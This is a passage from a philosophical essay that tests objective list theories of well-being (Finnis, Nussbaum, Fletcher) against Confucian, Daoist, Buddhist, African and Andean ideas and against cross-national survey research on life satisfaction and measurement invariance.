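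Whether filial piety is missing from the lists depends on how broadly we describe friendship. Finnis's sociability probably includes a daughter's devotion to her mother. But if Fletcher's friendship requires something like equality, his list includes her devotion only as a virtue and leaves out the relationship itself. Harmony may also be missing. *Well-being and morality in Chinese culture* gives it a central role in Chinese ideas of well-being, though sociability may cover much of it.

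The Confucians come closest to rejecting autonomy. In the *Analects*, a son may gently criticise his parents, but if they don't listen he must follow them without resentment. He should also keep to his father's ways for three years after his father dies. Confucius denied that a man known as Upright Gong was upright, because the man had reported his father for theft.

But Confucius wanted people to behave well without being forced to. He recommended constant self-examination, and said that at seventy he could follow his heart's desires without overstepping the bounds of propriety. He seems to have objected more to acting against one's parents than to directing one's own life. That view still conflicts with Hooker's claim that autonomy is good in itself, but less clearly with Finnis's practical reasonableness.

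### Can a role benefit someone who hates it?

Fletcher denies that social roles, work or membership of a community can by themselves make life go well for a woman who loathes them. He calls a theory that lists only these goods "intolerably alienating". His example comes from a Western text, Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates seems to accept such a theory for the class of people who produce things.

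A Confucian account need not imply that a role benefits everyone who carries out its duties. Suppose a woman called Mei lives with her widowed father, cooks his meals, and performs the proper rites at her mother's grave, but despises him. If carrying out the duties of a role were enough to benefit her, this part of her life would be going well.

Confucius would have disagreed because, as Yang explains, he thought filial piety required a feeling of reverence, without which we would be no different from dogs and horses. Mei feels no reverence, so she doesn't have filial piety at all. Fletcher similarly says that nobody can have friendship without affection. If requiring affection is enough to stop friendship from being alienating, requiring reverence should be enough for filial piety too.

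Reichlin objected to Fletcher that someone can be fond of a friend without wanting the friendship. A similar example tests the Confucian account. Suppose Mei loves and reveres her father but wishes she weren't the one looking after him, because she had hoped to become a surveyor in another city. The *Analects* has an answer that Fletcher lacks. It praises "harmonious ease" in ritual, so Mei, who is fond of her father but not at ease with looking after him, doesn't yet have the whole of the good.

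In *Well-Being as an Object of Moral Concern*, Tiwald suggests another reason why a role need not be alienating. His Confucian-inspired account centres on relationships in which each person benefits when the other does. He compares this to wanting your own team to win, which is neither selfish nor disinterested. If Mei came to see her father's good days as good for her too, she would no longer think of caring for him only as the reason she gave up her career.

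A Confucian daughter like Mei learns from early childhood to obey her parents and accept their decisions without resentment. After thirty years she may well be at ease, but we could reasonably suspect an adaptive preference. Yang compares strict obedience to the scales a jazz musician must practise before she can improvise, and he thinks it mainly benefits the child. But a musician can stop taking lessons, and when she has finished them she can judge whether the scales were worth practising. Mei's training may have made it harder for her to judge, because it included learning not to oppose her parents.

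Fletcher's objection about alienation does not address this worry, because he asks whether a person has a favourable attitude, not how she acquired it. The Confucian account therefore escapes the objection, which was in any case aimed at theories that list only things like roles and membership. To decide whether filial piety belongs on his list, Fletcher would have to use his usual test. He would imagine two women with equal amounts of his six goods, only one of whom also cares for her father with reverence and ease, and ask whether that woman is better off.

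Yang's comparison with scales also suggests that obedience may not be a basic good, even on a Confucian list. Musicians practise scales for the sake of the music, and Yang calls filial piety the root of virtue and "not the flower", so obedience may matter only because it makes people virtuous.

### Daoist villagers and sceptics

Other Chinese writers had very different ideas. In *Well-Being and Daoism*, Tiwald discusses two classics, the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi*. Each is the work of several people, and he doubts that any of them called themselves Daoists.

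The *Daodejing* describes an ideal society of small villages. The villagers have savoury food, fine clothes, comfortable houses and customs that make them happy. They own labour-saving tools but never use them, and they keep records with knotted cords instead of writing. They can hear the dogs and chickens of the neighbouring state, but they grow old and die without going there.

Tiwald thinks an objective list theory fits this description better than hedonism or the desire theory, because happiness is only one good among several. The villagers also care more about staying alive than about wealth or glory. The *Daodejing*'s list therefore includes life, pleasure and happiness, which are also on at least one of ours, but it leaves out reading, travel and refined taste. According to one chapter, "the five colors blind our eyes", and fine music and flavours dull our senses too. As Tiwald reads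 it, connoisseurs wear themselves out pursuing such things and become insensitive to the qualities they prize.

Finnis could reply that the villagers still have some aesthetic experience and some knowledge, since they can enjoy a sunset and gossip about each other. He would be right about the sunset, because the complaint is about cultivated taste. His reply is harder to defend for knowledge, because the writers want the villagers to stay ignorant of how other people live, and even a very broad description of knowledge doesn't make that ignorance good for anyone.

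These writers would also object to giving special weight to people who have tried more than one way of life, a test that seemed sensible earlier. They distrust desires acquired from outside, which can easily overpower our natural ones. Tiwald points out that a villager who knew enough to make an informed choice about village life would no longer really belong to it. If a woman came home from the next state and said she could no longer bear the village, these writers would probably blame the journey for her discontent.

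It is sometimes fair to discount the judgment of someone who has left a way of life. A man who has taken up gambling is not obviously a better judge than his neighbours of whether life is dull without it. But if we always discounted such judgments, nobody who had left a village could ever give us a reason to think something was wrong with life there.

The *Zhuangzi* questions whether anyone knows what a good life is. It compares us to a mushroom that lives for a single morning and tries to draw conclusions about the whole day. One chapter argues that we can't know what the best life would be, and so can't know whether ordinary people are right to want comfort and fine clothes. It argues with more confidence that they pursue these things badly. They exhaust themselves acquiring more than they can enjoy, then spend their lives afraid of losing it. We can see this without a theory of well-being,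 because they are failing by their own standards.

If these doubts are justified, Fletcher's list is in trouble, but not because he is Western. A Confucian list would be no better supported.

The *Zhuangzi* nevertheless presents some lives as admirable. The best known are those of craftsmen, including a butcher and several woodcarvers, who become so absorbed in their work that they hardly seem to be the ones doing it. Tiwald translates the Chinese word for this, *wuwei*, as "nonaction". This absorbed work resembles what Fletcher calls achievement, and also Finnis's later description of play as skilful performance for its own sake. But the butcher works best when he doesn't care whether he succeeds, and Fletcher thinks achievement requires a desire or something like one. On Tiwald's reading, the butcher barely meets this requirement, because he still aims to do the job well although he has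 no emotional stake in it.

The *Zhuangzi* also describes people who take part in mourning rituals without feeling anything we would recognise as grief, whereas Confucius insisted on the feeling. It would therefore be misleading to say that "the Chinese" value ritual, since these writers, though they agree about attending the ceremony, disagree about what makes it worthwhile.

### Buddhist release from craving

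Buddhist writers reject more of the items on our lists. In ancient Indian texts, they rank homeless monks, who own little more than a robe and a begging bowl, above prosperous householders. Harris (2014), in *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics*, attributes this ranking to their belief that ordinary life is full of suffering, much of which we fail to notice.

Some suffering is obvious, such as grief or a stubbed toe. Buddhist texts also find suffering in pleasure, because pleasures end and we crave more. A monk called Bhaddiya, who had once been a king, kept exclaiming "what bliss" as he meditated. The other monks assumed he was thinking about his former riches. He explained that as a king he had lived in constant fear of losing them, despite his guards, and that his mind was only now at ease. Another text compares sensual pleasure to the relief a leper gets from scratching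 his sores.

Finally, the texts describe every moment of an unenlightened life, even a neutral one, as unsatisfactory, because it depends on causes we don't control and could turn into pain at any time. Harris compares this to living with an abusive partner. Someone in that position may point to the good days, but she can't fully enjoy them because she always wonders when the violence will start again.

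The problem is craving, which arises when people mistake passing things for lasting ones. Pleasure itself is acceptable, and the Buddha claimed that he could feel more of it in deep meditation than a king with every luxury. Harvey (2013), in *Buddhism and Human Flourishing*, describes the alternative to craving as a state without clinging, in which a person meets life's ups and downs with equanimity. None of our three lists includes this state. Fletcher's theory may still include it, since freedom from suffering might belong to the half he left for later.

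According to Harris, Buddhists can say that career, family, secular knowledge and sensual pleasure are not worth having in themselves. That would leave the virtues that lead to liberation, and perhaps freedom from suffering. Friendship is a difficult case. Harris accepts that long friendships and care for one's children have something in common with the Buddhist virtues of love and compassion, but such ties may also bind a person to the cycle of death and rebirth, in which she will go on suffering. Even enjoying poetry can bind her in this way.

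Much of this depends on whether there is a cycle of rebirth. Someone who doesn't believe in rebirth has less reason to think of her children as a snare, and her view isn't just a cultural preference. She and the monk may both want to avoid suffering but disagree about the facts. She still has to answer the claim that craving is never satisfied, which she can test in this life.

In Buddhism, ignorance causes craving, so understanding how things really are is extremely important. But this understanding seems to matter for the release it brings, whereas Finnis needs knowledge to be good in itself. Harris says that Buddhist texts don't clearly distinguish what is good in itself from what is good as a means, so we can't be sure that they treat even virtue as a basic good. He therefore thinks the texts are compatible with all three standard accounts of well-being, if we revise each account heavily.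 Christopher Gowans, who wrote the handbook's chapter on Buddhism, thinks that Buddhists have "much to say about well-being", but little that amounts to a philosophy of it.

In *An Abhidharmic Theory of Welfare*, Hidalgo quotes Gowans and argues that the early Buddhist tradition called Abhidharma does imply a particular theory of welfare. Most of its philosophers held that only simple, momentary qualities really exist, such as the redness of one patch at one instant. On this view, we talk about cars and persons because doing so is useful. Hidalgo takes "useful" to mean that such talk helps people live better. Using merely convenient objects to explain what living better is would therefore be circular, so anything good in itself must really exist. Friendship requires persons, and knowledge and virtue are complex states, so none of them meets this condition. Simple feelings do, but only pleasant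 ones seem good in themselves. Hidalgo concludes that Abhidharma supports hedonism.

He admits that he has no conclusive argument for ruling out every other simple quality, and Harris thinks Buddhist hedonism has grim prospects. It is also unclear whose good the pleasure would be if persons don't really exist. These philosophers may be rejecting the question of what benefits a person, in which case we can't count them as supporters of any list.

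Some modern writers want to restore some of the goods that the monks removed. Keown argues in *Buddhist Ethics* that the orthodox tradition has undervalued worldly goods. A post on the blog Love of All Wisdom, about *a book on how virtue helps us flourish* (2020), counts love, justice and self-respect, and probably some form of achievement, among the ends of a good life. The post describes this as a departure from traditional Buddhist philosophy, "though not necessarily practice". Most Buddhists have not been monks or nuns, and many have raised families and valued their friends.

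### African community and Andean good living

African philosophers have often had to reconstruct older ideas from proverbs and customs. A proverb found in several southern African languages says that a person is a person through other persons. Thaddeus Metz has developed a moral theory from ideas like this. In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), he argues that an action is right insofar as it produces harmony, which involves thinking of ourselves as "we" and caring about how each other's lives go. Elsewhere he says that this combination is roughly what English speakers call friendship. His theory is about how to act, not about well-being, but it gives a central place to friendship, the one good that all three of our philosophers list.

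The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti claimed in 1984 that people become persons by taking part in a community, and that they can fail to do so. None of our lists has an item called personhood. If Menkiti meant that people have to grow into good members of their community, Fletcher's list already includes much of this as virtue. If he meant that membership benefits people in some further way, the lists may be missing a good.

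The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected that Menkiti gave the community too much importance. Gyekye thought people can stand back from their community's customs and reject some of them, which is close to what Nussbaum means by practical reason. African philosophers therefore disagree about individual choice, much as Deveaux and Nussbaum do.

Metz also has critics who doubt that such ideas describe how Africans live now. In *The End of Ubuntu* (2013), Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argue that a new South African elite promoted *ubuntu*, a southern African name for these ideas, after apartheid. They think it suited a kind of small community that has largely disappeared. Harmony could still benefit people even if they are right, but their criticism makes it harder to treat Metz's theory as a report of what most Africans believe.

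The best-known Andean account is more recent in its present form. Ecuador's 2008 constitution commits the country to *buen vivir*, or "good living", which translates the Kichwa phrase *sumak kawsay*. Bolivia's 2009 constitution uses a similar Aymara phrase. Supporters generally use these phrases to mean living well together in a community that includes the land.

Finnis's sociability covers the first part of this, and Nussbaum's Other Species covers some of the second, but Other Species is a person's opportunity to live with concern for animals, plants and nature. Many supporters of *buen vivir* think that the land itself is part of the community whose life goes well or badly, and Ecuador's constitution gives nature legal rights. They disagree with Nussbaum about whose good we should be discussing, so adding an item to a list of what is good for a person can't settle the disagreement. They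 also reject endless economic growth, but none of the philosophers discussed here lists wealth as a basic good.

Scholars dispute how traditional *buen vivir* is. The anthropologist Andreu Viola has argued that it is largely a modern construction. Even if he is right, Andean villagers may have valued what the term describes long before it was coined. The constitution's chapter on *buen vivir* includes rights to food, education, housing and health, much like Nussbaum's list. But its drafters were familiar with international human rights, so the similarity may reflect borrowing rather than independent agreement.

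### How different the lists would be

The table puts each account's main items into the three groups. Several could go elsewhere, for the reasons already given.

| Account | On our lists under another name | Missing from our lists | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian | Virtue; shared joy | Ritual performed with ease; perhaps filial piety | Acting against one's parents |
| *Daodejing* | Life; simple pleasures | Contentment with one's own village | Literacy; travel; refined taste |
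| *Zhuangzi* | Skilled work, as achievement or play | Calm about failure and death | Confidence in any fixed list |
| Buddhist | Virtue | Release from craving | Sensual pleasure; career; family; secular knowledge |
| African (Metz, Menkiti) | Harmony, as friendship | Perhaps personhood as an achievement | No listed good |
| Andean | Living well together | Community with the land | No listed good |

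The second line of the parochialism charge is therefore true, since none of these authors would have written Finnis's, Nussbaum's or Fletcher's list. But they would not have written each other's lists either. Confucius said that he set his mind on learning at fifteen, while the *Daodejing* recommends villages where people can't read. People from the same country can disagree about learning as much as people from different continents.

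Living well with other people has the widest support. The nearest thing to an exception is the eighth-century monk Śāntideva, who praised living at the foot of a tree, away from all human contact, but also attached great importance to compassion. Friendship between two people who are especially fond of each other has less support, because a Buddhist may regard special attachments as a source of suffering.

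These accounts give less support to knowledge for its own sake and refined aesthetic experience. Many Christian ascetics have also distrusted books and beautiful things, so this doesn't show that these goods are distinctively Western. But Finnis can't say that everyone who has thought about them carefully finds their value evident.

The missing items raise a different question, which the call for papers *Particulars of Well-Being* also asks, about whether some goods are internal to particular traditions. Ease in performing Confucian ritual might benefit only people who grew up with the ritual. If it is a basic good for them, Fletcher's list is incomplete for them, though all six of his goods could still benefit them.

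### Whose ideals, and in whose words

These texts come from people who were no more typical of their societies than professors are of ours. The monks who ranked the monastic life above all others were judging in their own favour, as Aristotle was when he said that philosophers flourish most. One text Harris mentions urges married men on the Buddhist path to scorn their wives, whose own views we don't know.

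Bhaddiya is a better witness than most monks because he had lived both in a palace and as a beggar. But we know about him only from Buddhist scriptures, which probably would not have included a king who tried monastic life and went home disappointed.

The *Daodejing* praises the life of villagers who could not read, unlike the people who wrote it, so there is less reason to suspect that it simply favors its writers' own way of life. But its advice begins with reducing the size of the state, so it seems to be for rulers, who might find ignorant subjects convenient. The villagers could not have written down whether they were happy with the arrangement.

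Translation can also make two traditions appear to agree or disagree. According to a reader's notes on *Confucianism and the Philosophy of Well-being* (2024), Kim connects well-being with the Chinese word *li*, meaning benefit, but takes the Confucians' ideal life as his account of well-being. The *Mencius* opens with Mencius rebuking a king for asking about *li*, so if *li* means well-being, Mencius appears to dismiss the subject. If well-being is the ideal life, it includes virtue by definition, and we can't present that as something the Confucians discovered about what benefits people. Luo (2021) thinks it is worth checking modern scholars' claims about virtue and happiness against the *Analects* and the *Mencius*, which would be unnecessary if definitions settled the answer.

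Translations of the Buddhist word *sukha* also differ. *Buddhist and Psychological Perspectives on Emotions and Well-Being* translates it as "enduring happiness", but Harris uses it in a phrase for pleasant sensations, which don't endure. A reader who saw only one of these translations could easily conclude that Buddhists agree with Fletcher about happiness, or with hedonists about pleasure.

Translation can also hide differences between Western texts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that *eudaimonia*, the Greek word usually translated as "happiness", applied only to human beings and suggested that the gods or fortune had favoured them. We therefore can't assume that Aristotle and Fletcher are discussing exactly the same thing, even though Fletcher's handbook has a chapter on Aristotle.

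Even a good translation may leave us unsure whether a text is about well-being. The villagers in the *Daodejing* prefer staying alive to winning glory. Tiwald suggests they may think life benefits a person more than glory does, which would help us work out what is on their list of goods. He also suggests they may care more about their own welfare than about glory, in which case we can't tell from their preference whether they think glory benefits anyone.

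## What cross-national questionnaires show

Psychologists and polling companies have asked hundreds of thousands of people about their lives. They ask people how much friendship they have, for example, and separately how satisfied they are with their lives, then check whether people with more friendship are more satisfied. If this holds in every country, it looks like evidence of universal benefit. Researchers seldom ask whether friendship is good, whereas ethnographies and old texts mostly record what people praise, which bears more directly on universal recognition.

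### Whom the researchers asked

Most participants in psychological research have been *WEIRD*, which stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced the term in 2010 to warn colleagues that such people are a small and rather unusual part of humanity. Even if American students with close friends are happier than those without them, surveying more American students won't show whether the same is true everywhere.

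Four studies are especially useful because they cover a wider range of places. *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (Tay and Diener, 2011) uses Gallup polls from 123 countries. *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) reports two surveys, the first of about 680 Chinese school pupils and Belgian students and the second of 1,051 university students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first answers from 202,898 people in 22 countries, whom the researchers plan to question every year for five years. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews at 19 rural sites with 2,966 people, many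 of them Indigenous, who live mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging.

A study can cover several countries and still sample similar people. The Peruvians in Chen and colleagues' second study were 244 students in Lima. Of these, 87 per cent were women and 72 per cent had fathers who had been to university. They may have had more in common with students in Flanders than with farmers in the Andes. If education makes people value autonomy, comparing students in four countries won't reveal it. Chen and colleagues recommend testing their theory on poorer and less educated people.

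VanderWeele and colleagues had better samples, which roughly represent each country's whole population, and 22 per cent of participants had at most eight years of education. But the study included no countries classed as low-income, and mainland China joined only in the second wave.

A survey given in Kenya can also have a Western bias if all its questions come from Harvard. VanderWeele and colleagues drew on many cultures' perspectives when they wrote their survey. Their main measure is an index with two questions on each of six subjects: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They left out the well-being of the community because they thought cultures might agree more about what is good for an individual. They also left out spiritual well-being, on which followers of different religions find it hard to agree. These decisions are sensible, but they mean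 the index mostly covers what its designers already expected people everywhere to accept. Supporters of *buen vivir* might say that it omits the most important part of well-being.

None of the twelve questions is about knowledge, beauty or play, so three of Finnis's seven goods are missing too. The ethnographies gave little evidence about whether people value these three for their own sake, and the questionnaires add none.

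### What goes with a satisfying life

People who had more of what Tay and Diener counted as needs, from food and safety to close relationships and control over their own lives, generally thought or felt that their lives were going better. The pattern was much the same in every region of the world. In a University of Illinois press release, Diener said that this largely supported the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who thought that all human beings share a set of needs. But Maslow is famous for the idea that food and safety come first, and Diener said that people can report good relationships even when they don't have enough of either. This partly answers the suspicion that the philosophers' lists suit only comfortable people.

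Chen and colleagues tested a theory that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy, relatedness and competence. Relatedness, the experience of close and genuine connection with others, resembles friendship. Competence, the experience of being able to do what one sets out to do, has something in common with achievement.

In the first study, the researchers measured well-being by self-esteem and the absence of depressive symptoms. Autonomy and competence both predicted it, with coefficients of 0.36 and 0.41. The 0.41 means roughly that, other things being equal, students one standard deviation above average in competence were 0.41 standard deviations above average in well-being. Relatedness added almost nothing (0.04). In the second study, autonomy (0.42) and relatedness (0.23) predicted life satisfaction and competence didn't, though all three predicted how alive and energetic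 the students felt.

Nobody should edit Fletcher's list based on these results, since that would mean removing friendship after the first study, then restoring it and removing achievement after the second. A likely reason the results differ is that the researchers had changed what they counted as well-being. Diener made a similar point in the press release when he said that different needs produce different types of well-being.

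Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between countries in the strength of these links. This doesn't show that the links are equally strong, because the main analysis in the second study had fewer than 150 students from each country, and samples that small can detect only fairly large differences. Chen and colleagues also cite a contrary result from 1999, when Oishi and colleagues found that people's satisfaction with themselves and their autonomy predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualist countries. If that is right, autonomy may still benefit everyone but matter more in some places than in others, which none of our three philosophers denies.

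VanderWeele and colleagues included relationships in their index, so they can't use the whole index to test whether relationships matter, but we can use it to look at some other goods. On average across the 22 countries, married people scored 7.34 out of 10, compared with 6.92 for those who had never married and 6.85 for those who had divorced. In India and Tanzania, though, single people scored higher than married people, by 0.39 and 0.35 points.

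The averages are weak evidence for Finnis's view, because healthy and cheerful people may find it easier to marry, and because marriage often brings company and a second income. The results from India and Tanzania are weak evidence against it, since married people there may have more to worry about, and something can be good in itself and still bring troubles.

The results for religion are more puzzling. People who attended services more than once a week scored 7.67, and those who never attended scored 6.86. The gap was 2.33 points in Hong Kong but only 0.15 in India, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Few people would say that religion matters less in India than in Hong Kong. Much Hindu worship takes place at home, so attendance may be a poor measure of religion there, and the researchers may have missed a local form of the good.

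Their most uniform results concern harm. Adults who remembered abuse in childhood had lower scores in every country where the researchers asked about it, by about a third of a point on average, after allowing for childhood health and family finances. People who had felt like outsiders while growing up also had lower scores. Unhappy people may remember their childhoods as worse than they were, but VanderWeele and colleagues argue that this bias would have to be at least as strong as the links to fully explain them. These results fit Gavran Miloš's suggestion that we should start from what is bad for people, and they give some support to including bodily integrity and affiliation on a list like Nussbaum's.

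### When the same number means different things

Before we compare answers from different countries, we need to know whether the questions work in the same way in all of them. A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if its scores mean the same thing in different groups. A simple formula helps to explain what can go wrong:

observed score = intercept + loading × true level + error

The true level is how much of something a person really has, such as satisfaction with her life. The loading is how many points her score rises when the true level rises by one. The intercept is a fixed amount that a group's way of answering adds to or subtracts from everyone's score. The error is the effect of chance events, such as a headache on the day of the interview, and it averages out to about zero in a large group.

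Suppose people in two countries have the same average true level of satisfaction, 5, and the loading is 1 in both. In the first country the intercept is 0. In the second, people think it boastful to praise their own lives, and the intercept is −1. The average scores are 0 + 1 × 5 = 5 in the first country and −1 + 1 × 5 = 4 in the second. People in the second country appear less satisfied only because their intercept is lower.

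Researchers test for three levels of equality, from the least to the most demanding:

- *Structure*: the same questions belong together in every group. For example, all the questions about relationships seem to measure one thing.
- *Loadings*: a rise in the true level produces the same rise in the score in every group.
- *Intercepts*: people with the same true level get the same score, on average, whichever group they belong to.

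Suppose that gaining a close friend raises a person's true satisfaction by 1. In the example, the average person's score would rise from 5 to 6 in the first country and from 4 to 5 in the second, so we could compare how much difference a friend makes, even though we couldn't compare the averages. But if the loading in the second country were only 0.5, the same friend would add only half a point there, and we might wrongly conclude that friendship matters less. We therefore need equal loadings to compare how strongly a good is associated with satisfaction in different countries, and equal intercepts as well to compare their average satisfaction.

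Chen and colleagues removed some questions in their second study, after which their measures passed the tests for structure and loadings. They didn't test intercepts, so although the Chinese students averaged 3.42 out of 5 for autonomy and the Peruvians 4.24, we can't conclude that the Peruvian students have more autonomy. Chen and colleagues criticise Tay and Diener for not testing whether their measures of needs were equivalent across countries, so we can't assume that those measures meet any of the three levels of equivalence. Galbraith and colleagues asked only one question about satisfaction, so the usual tests won't work, because they compare the answers to several questions.

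VanderWeele and colleagues report that answers to their twelve questions are fairly consistent with each other within every country, but this doesn't establish equal loadings or intercepts across countries. Average scores on the index range from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia. The researchers warn against treating these figures as rankings, because people may understand the questions and the scales differently.

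They do think Japan's low scores are more than a habit of choosing numbers in the middle of the scale, since the pattern remains when they count only two possible answers to each question. This check is reasonable but doesn't rule out modesty. A modest person may say no to a question when a less modest person with an equally good life says yes. Even the test for equal intercepts could miss this if modesty lowered people's answers to all the questions together.

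### A thinner kind of autonomy

To reach equal loadings, Chen and colleagues removed four questions about needs, each of which worked differently in one of the countries. Three were about autonomy. In China, "I feel free to do things my own way" and "I feel like I have a real say in the things I do" fitted badly with the other answers, as did "I feel I can be myself in the things I do" in Peru. Chen and colleagues suspect that the Chinese wording of the first two suggests independence from other people, which they didn't intend to measure.

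Removing these questions was right if the aim was to measure the same thing in every country. But the remaining questions are those that students in all four countries seem to have understood in the same way. Keeping only such questions makes a scale look more universal than the idea behind it, much as Nussbaum's thin definitions left out whatever the Greeks and the Christians disagreed about.

Chen and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean acting willingly rather than under pressure. In this sense, a woman who follows her mother's advice because she trusts her is autonomous, while a woman whose friends have nagged her into living alone is not. The farmer who leaves important questions to his village elders would probably score high on autonomy, as would Mei if she came to look after her father with the ease that Confucius recommended.

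The finding therefore gives some support to the view that feeling forced to live in a certain way is bad for people in very different cultures. Few critics of Nussbaum's list would deny that. It gives much less support to Badhwar's conception of autonomy, which requires people to think for themselves about important matters, or to Nussbaum's idea that everyone should be able to reflect critically on the planning of her life. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier studies, one of them of Belgian adolescents, in which well-being was more strongly associated with acting willingly than with making decisions independently. If that is true even in Belgium, Deveaux has some evidence that philosophers overrate independent choice in their own societies as well as in others.

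### Goods for people who do not want them

An objective list theorist thinks that friendship is good even for someone who doesn't want it. Chen and colleagues tried to test a very similar idea. In their first study, they asked students how important each need was to them and how far they satisfied it. If autonomy benefited only people who valued it, its link with well-being should have been stronger among the students who called it important. They found no significant difference for any of the three needs. In the second study, they asked how much the students wanted more of each, and the strength of this desire made no significant difference either. They conclude that people benefit from satisfying these needs even if they don't value or desire them.

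But hardly anyone in the first study seems to have been indifferent to the needs. Average importance ratings ran from 3.93 to 4.68 on a 1-to-5 scale, so the researchers were mostly comparing students who valued a need very highly with students who valued it a little less. The Chinese students' answers about autonomy were also inconsistent. They scored 0.47 for having autonomy and 0.41 for valuing it, on a measure of consistency where researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. Researchers can easily miss a real difference with measures this poor, although Chen and colleagues used a statistical method that partly corrects for the problem.

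The second study has a different weakness. The students rated how much they would like certain changes, such as a life in which other people no longer pressured them. A student who already lives like that has no reason to want the change, and students who reported more autonomy did want it less (the correlation was −0.34). A low rating may therefore have meant that a student had enough autonomy, not that she didn't care about it.

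So we learn little from either study about the nun who regrets her friendship, or about a natural solitary. To learn about them, researchers would have to find people who sincerely don't want close relationships and compare those who have them anyway with those who don't. Chen and colleagues mention a 2006 study by Carvallo and Gabriel that comes close. Its participants had a dismissive attachment style, meaning they avoided intimacy and prized their independence, but they still benefited from feeling connected to others. If researchers found the same in Kenya, India and Peru, they would have good evidence that the benefits of relationships don't depend on a person's culture or on her own opinion of them.

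Even then, the results would be averages, so they could not show that a good benefits every person. Friendship and well-being could be strongly linked in a country of fifty million people even if friendship did nothing for a few hundred thousand of them.

### High scores and little money

Income is one of the best-known predictors of how people rate their lives. Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder, with the best possible life at the top and the worst at the bottom, and to say which step they are on. The World Happiness Report uses these answers. According to Galbraith and colleagues, no country with a national income below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5 out of 10 in the 2022 edition.

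The people Galbraith and colleagues interviewed had much less money than that. At most of the 19 sites the estimated income was less than 1,000 dollars a person a year, and only 64 per cent of households had received any cash during the study. Yet their average satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. Four sites averaged more than 8, as high as in the richest countries, and the lowest averaged 5.1. *Happy without money*, an earlier study of communities in two countries, also found the highest satisfaction where people used money least. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found satisfaction only slightly above the middle of the scale.

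Some of the contrast with Gallup comes from the wording. Galbraith and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were, without using Gallup's image of a ladder. When researchers have asked the same populations both questions, answers about satisfaction have usually been 0.3 to 0.6 points higher, and the difference has been larger where incomes are low. Galbraith and colleagues suggest that the ladder wording may tie answers more closely to income, perhaps because it makes people think about rank.

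Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026) compare the ladder, life satisfaction and happiness questions directly. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* relates each one to 15 facts about people's childhoods and circumstances, in the same 22 countries that VanderWeele and colleagues studied. Another paper using those data gives its main result in its title, *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Cantril's ladder is the one Gallup uses). We should expect part of this difference if flourishing means a high score on VanderWeele's index, because the first question in the index is about life satisfaction.

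The difference in wording probably doesn't explain an average above 8 in a village with almost no cash. Galbraith and colleagues also found that household wealth explained only about 5 per cent of the differences in satisfaction between individuals. When they took account of which village people lived in, they could explain about 35 per cent. Something about the villages matters more than household wealth, and the researchers suggest it may be trust, social support or closeness to nature, which other researchers have linked to satisfaction. *Happy just because* asked people to explain their answers. Many who were satisfied gave no detailed reason. In all three societies, the reasons people did give included health and, less often, social life.

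None of our three philosophers lists wealth, so people who are satisfied without it don't contradict their lists. But some of these communities struggle to meet basic needs and stay healthy. Suppose a woman in one of the villages can't read, has lost two children to diseases that a clinic would have cured, and rates her life at nine out of ten. Nussbaum might think she has adapted to what she could get. A critic might reply that she has her sisters, her garden and the forest, and knows her own life better than Nussbaum does. Both could be partly right, and we can't use her rating to decide between them.

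### Satisfaction as a yardstick

Even if we solved all these measurement problems and found that people with close friends are more satisfied in every country, that wouldn't show that friendship is a basic good. People with jobs scored 7.20 on VanderWeele and colleagues' index and unemployed people 6.51, and richer people tend to be more satisfied than poorer ones, but money is a standard example of something that is merely useful. Friendship could also be just a reliable cause of satisfaction. A hedonist who thinks friends are good for us only because we enjoy their company would expect the same results.

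If Ruth and Ines, the two retired teachers, are equally satisfied with their lives, a question about satisfaction can't show whether Ruth is better off for having a friend, no matter how many countries researchers survey.

A good can also benefit someone without raising her satisfaction. The amateur detective who died believing that she had solved her case might well have given her life a high score. She would probably also have agreed with "I feel confident that I can do things well", a competence item in Chen and colleagues' questionnaire. Their scale measures whether people feel competent, but an objective list theorist who values achievement wants to know whether they have achieved anything. Similarly, a man whose friends secretly despise him may report that the people he cares about also care about him.

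Anyone who uses satisfaction to decide what belongs on the list assumes that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it is satisfied. Objective list theorists deny this, and if it were true we wouldn't need a list. The assumption may also not be culturally neutral. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* hypothesizes that people are guided by several conceptions of a life worth living, and that maximizing happiness is only one of them.

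People's satisfaction, like their wishes, may also reflect their neighbours' standards. In a society that pities single women, a wife may be satisfied partly because she has the husband everyone thinks she should have. The link between marriage and satisfaction would then be evidence of what her culture values, and finding the same link in every culture would show only that marriage is universally recognised as good.

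Depression is less open to this objection, because feeling sad and exhausted doesn't require judging one's life. In Chen and colleagues' second study, students who felt pressured, excluded or incapable had more symptoms of depression, and this link did not differ significantly between the four countries. But depression can also make people feel excluded when they aren't. The students answered all the questions at about the same time, so we can't tell whether these feelings or the depression came first.

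Questionnaires are still relevant to the lists. Fletcher includes happiness and pleasure among his goods, so what makes people happy matters to his list. And when a person says how satisfied she is with her life, she is partly making a reflective judgment about it, and philosophers rely on such judgments too. If people with close friends were no more satisfied than people without them in most of the world, we would have some reason to wonder whether friendship is as good as we think. That evidence would not be conclusive, because friends bring worries too.

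Reichlin's theory depends most on evidence of this kind, since his conditions concern what people welcome once they have it and miss once they lose it. A single survey can't test these conditions well, because it compares different people at one time. VanderWeele and colleagues ask about having an intimate friend and plan to survey the same people again, so they may be able to see what happens to people in Nairobi or Manila who make or lose such a friend. They would need to ask about more than satisfaction, though, since a widow may be as satisfied as ever after three years and still miss her husband.

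## What people say when asked what a good life is

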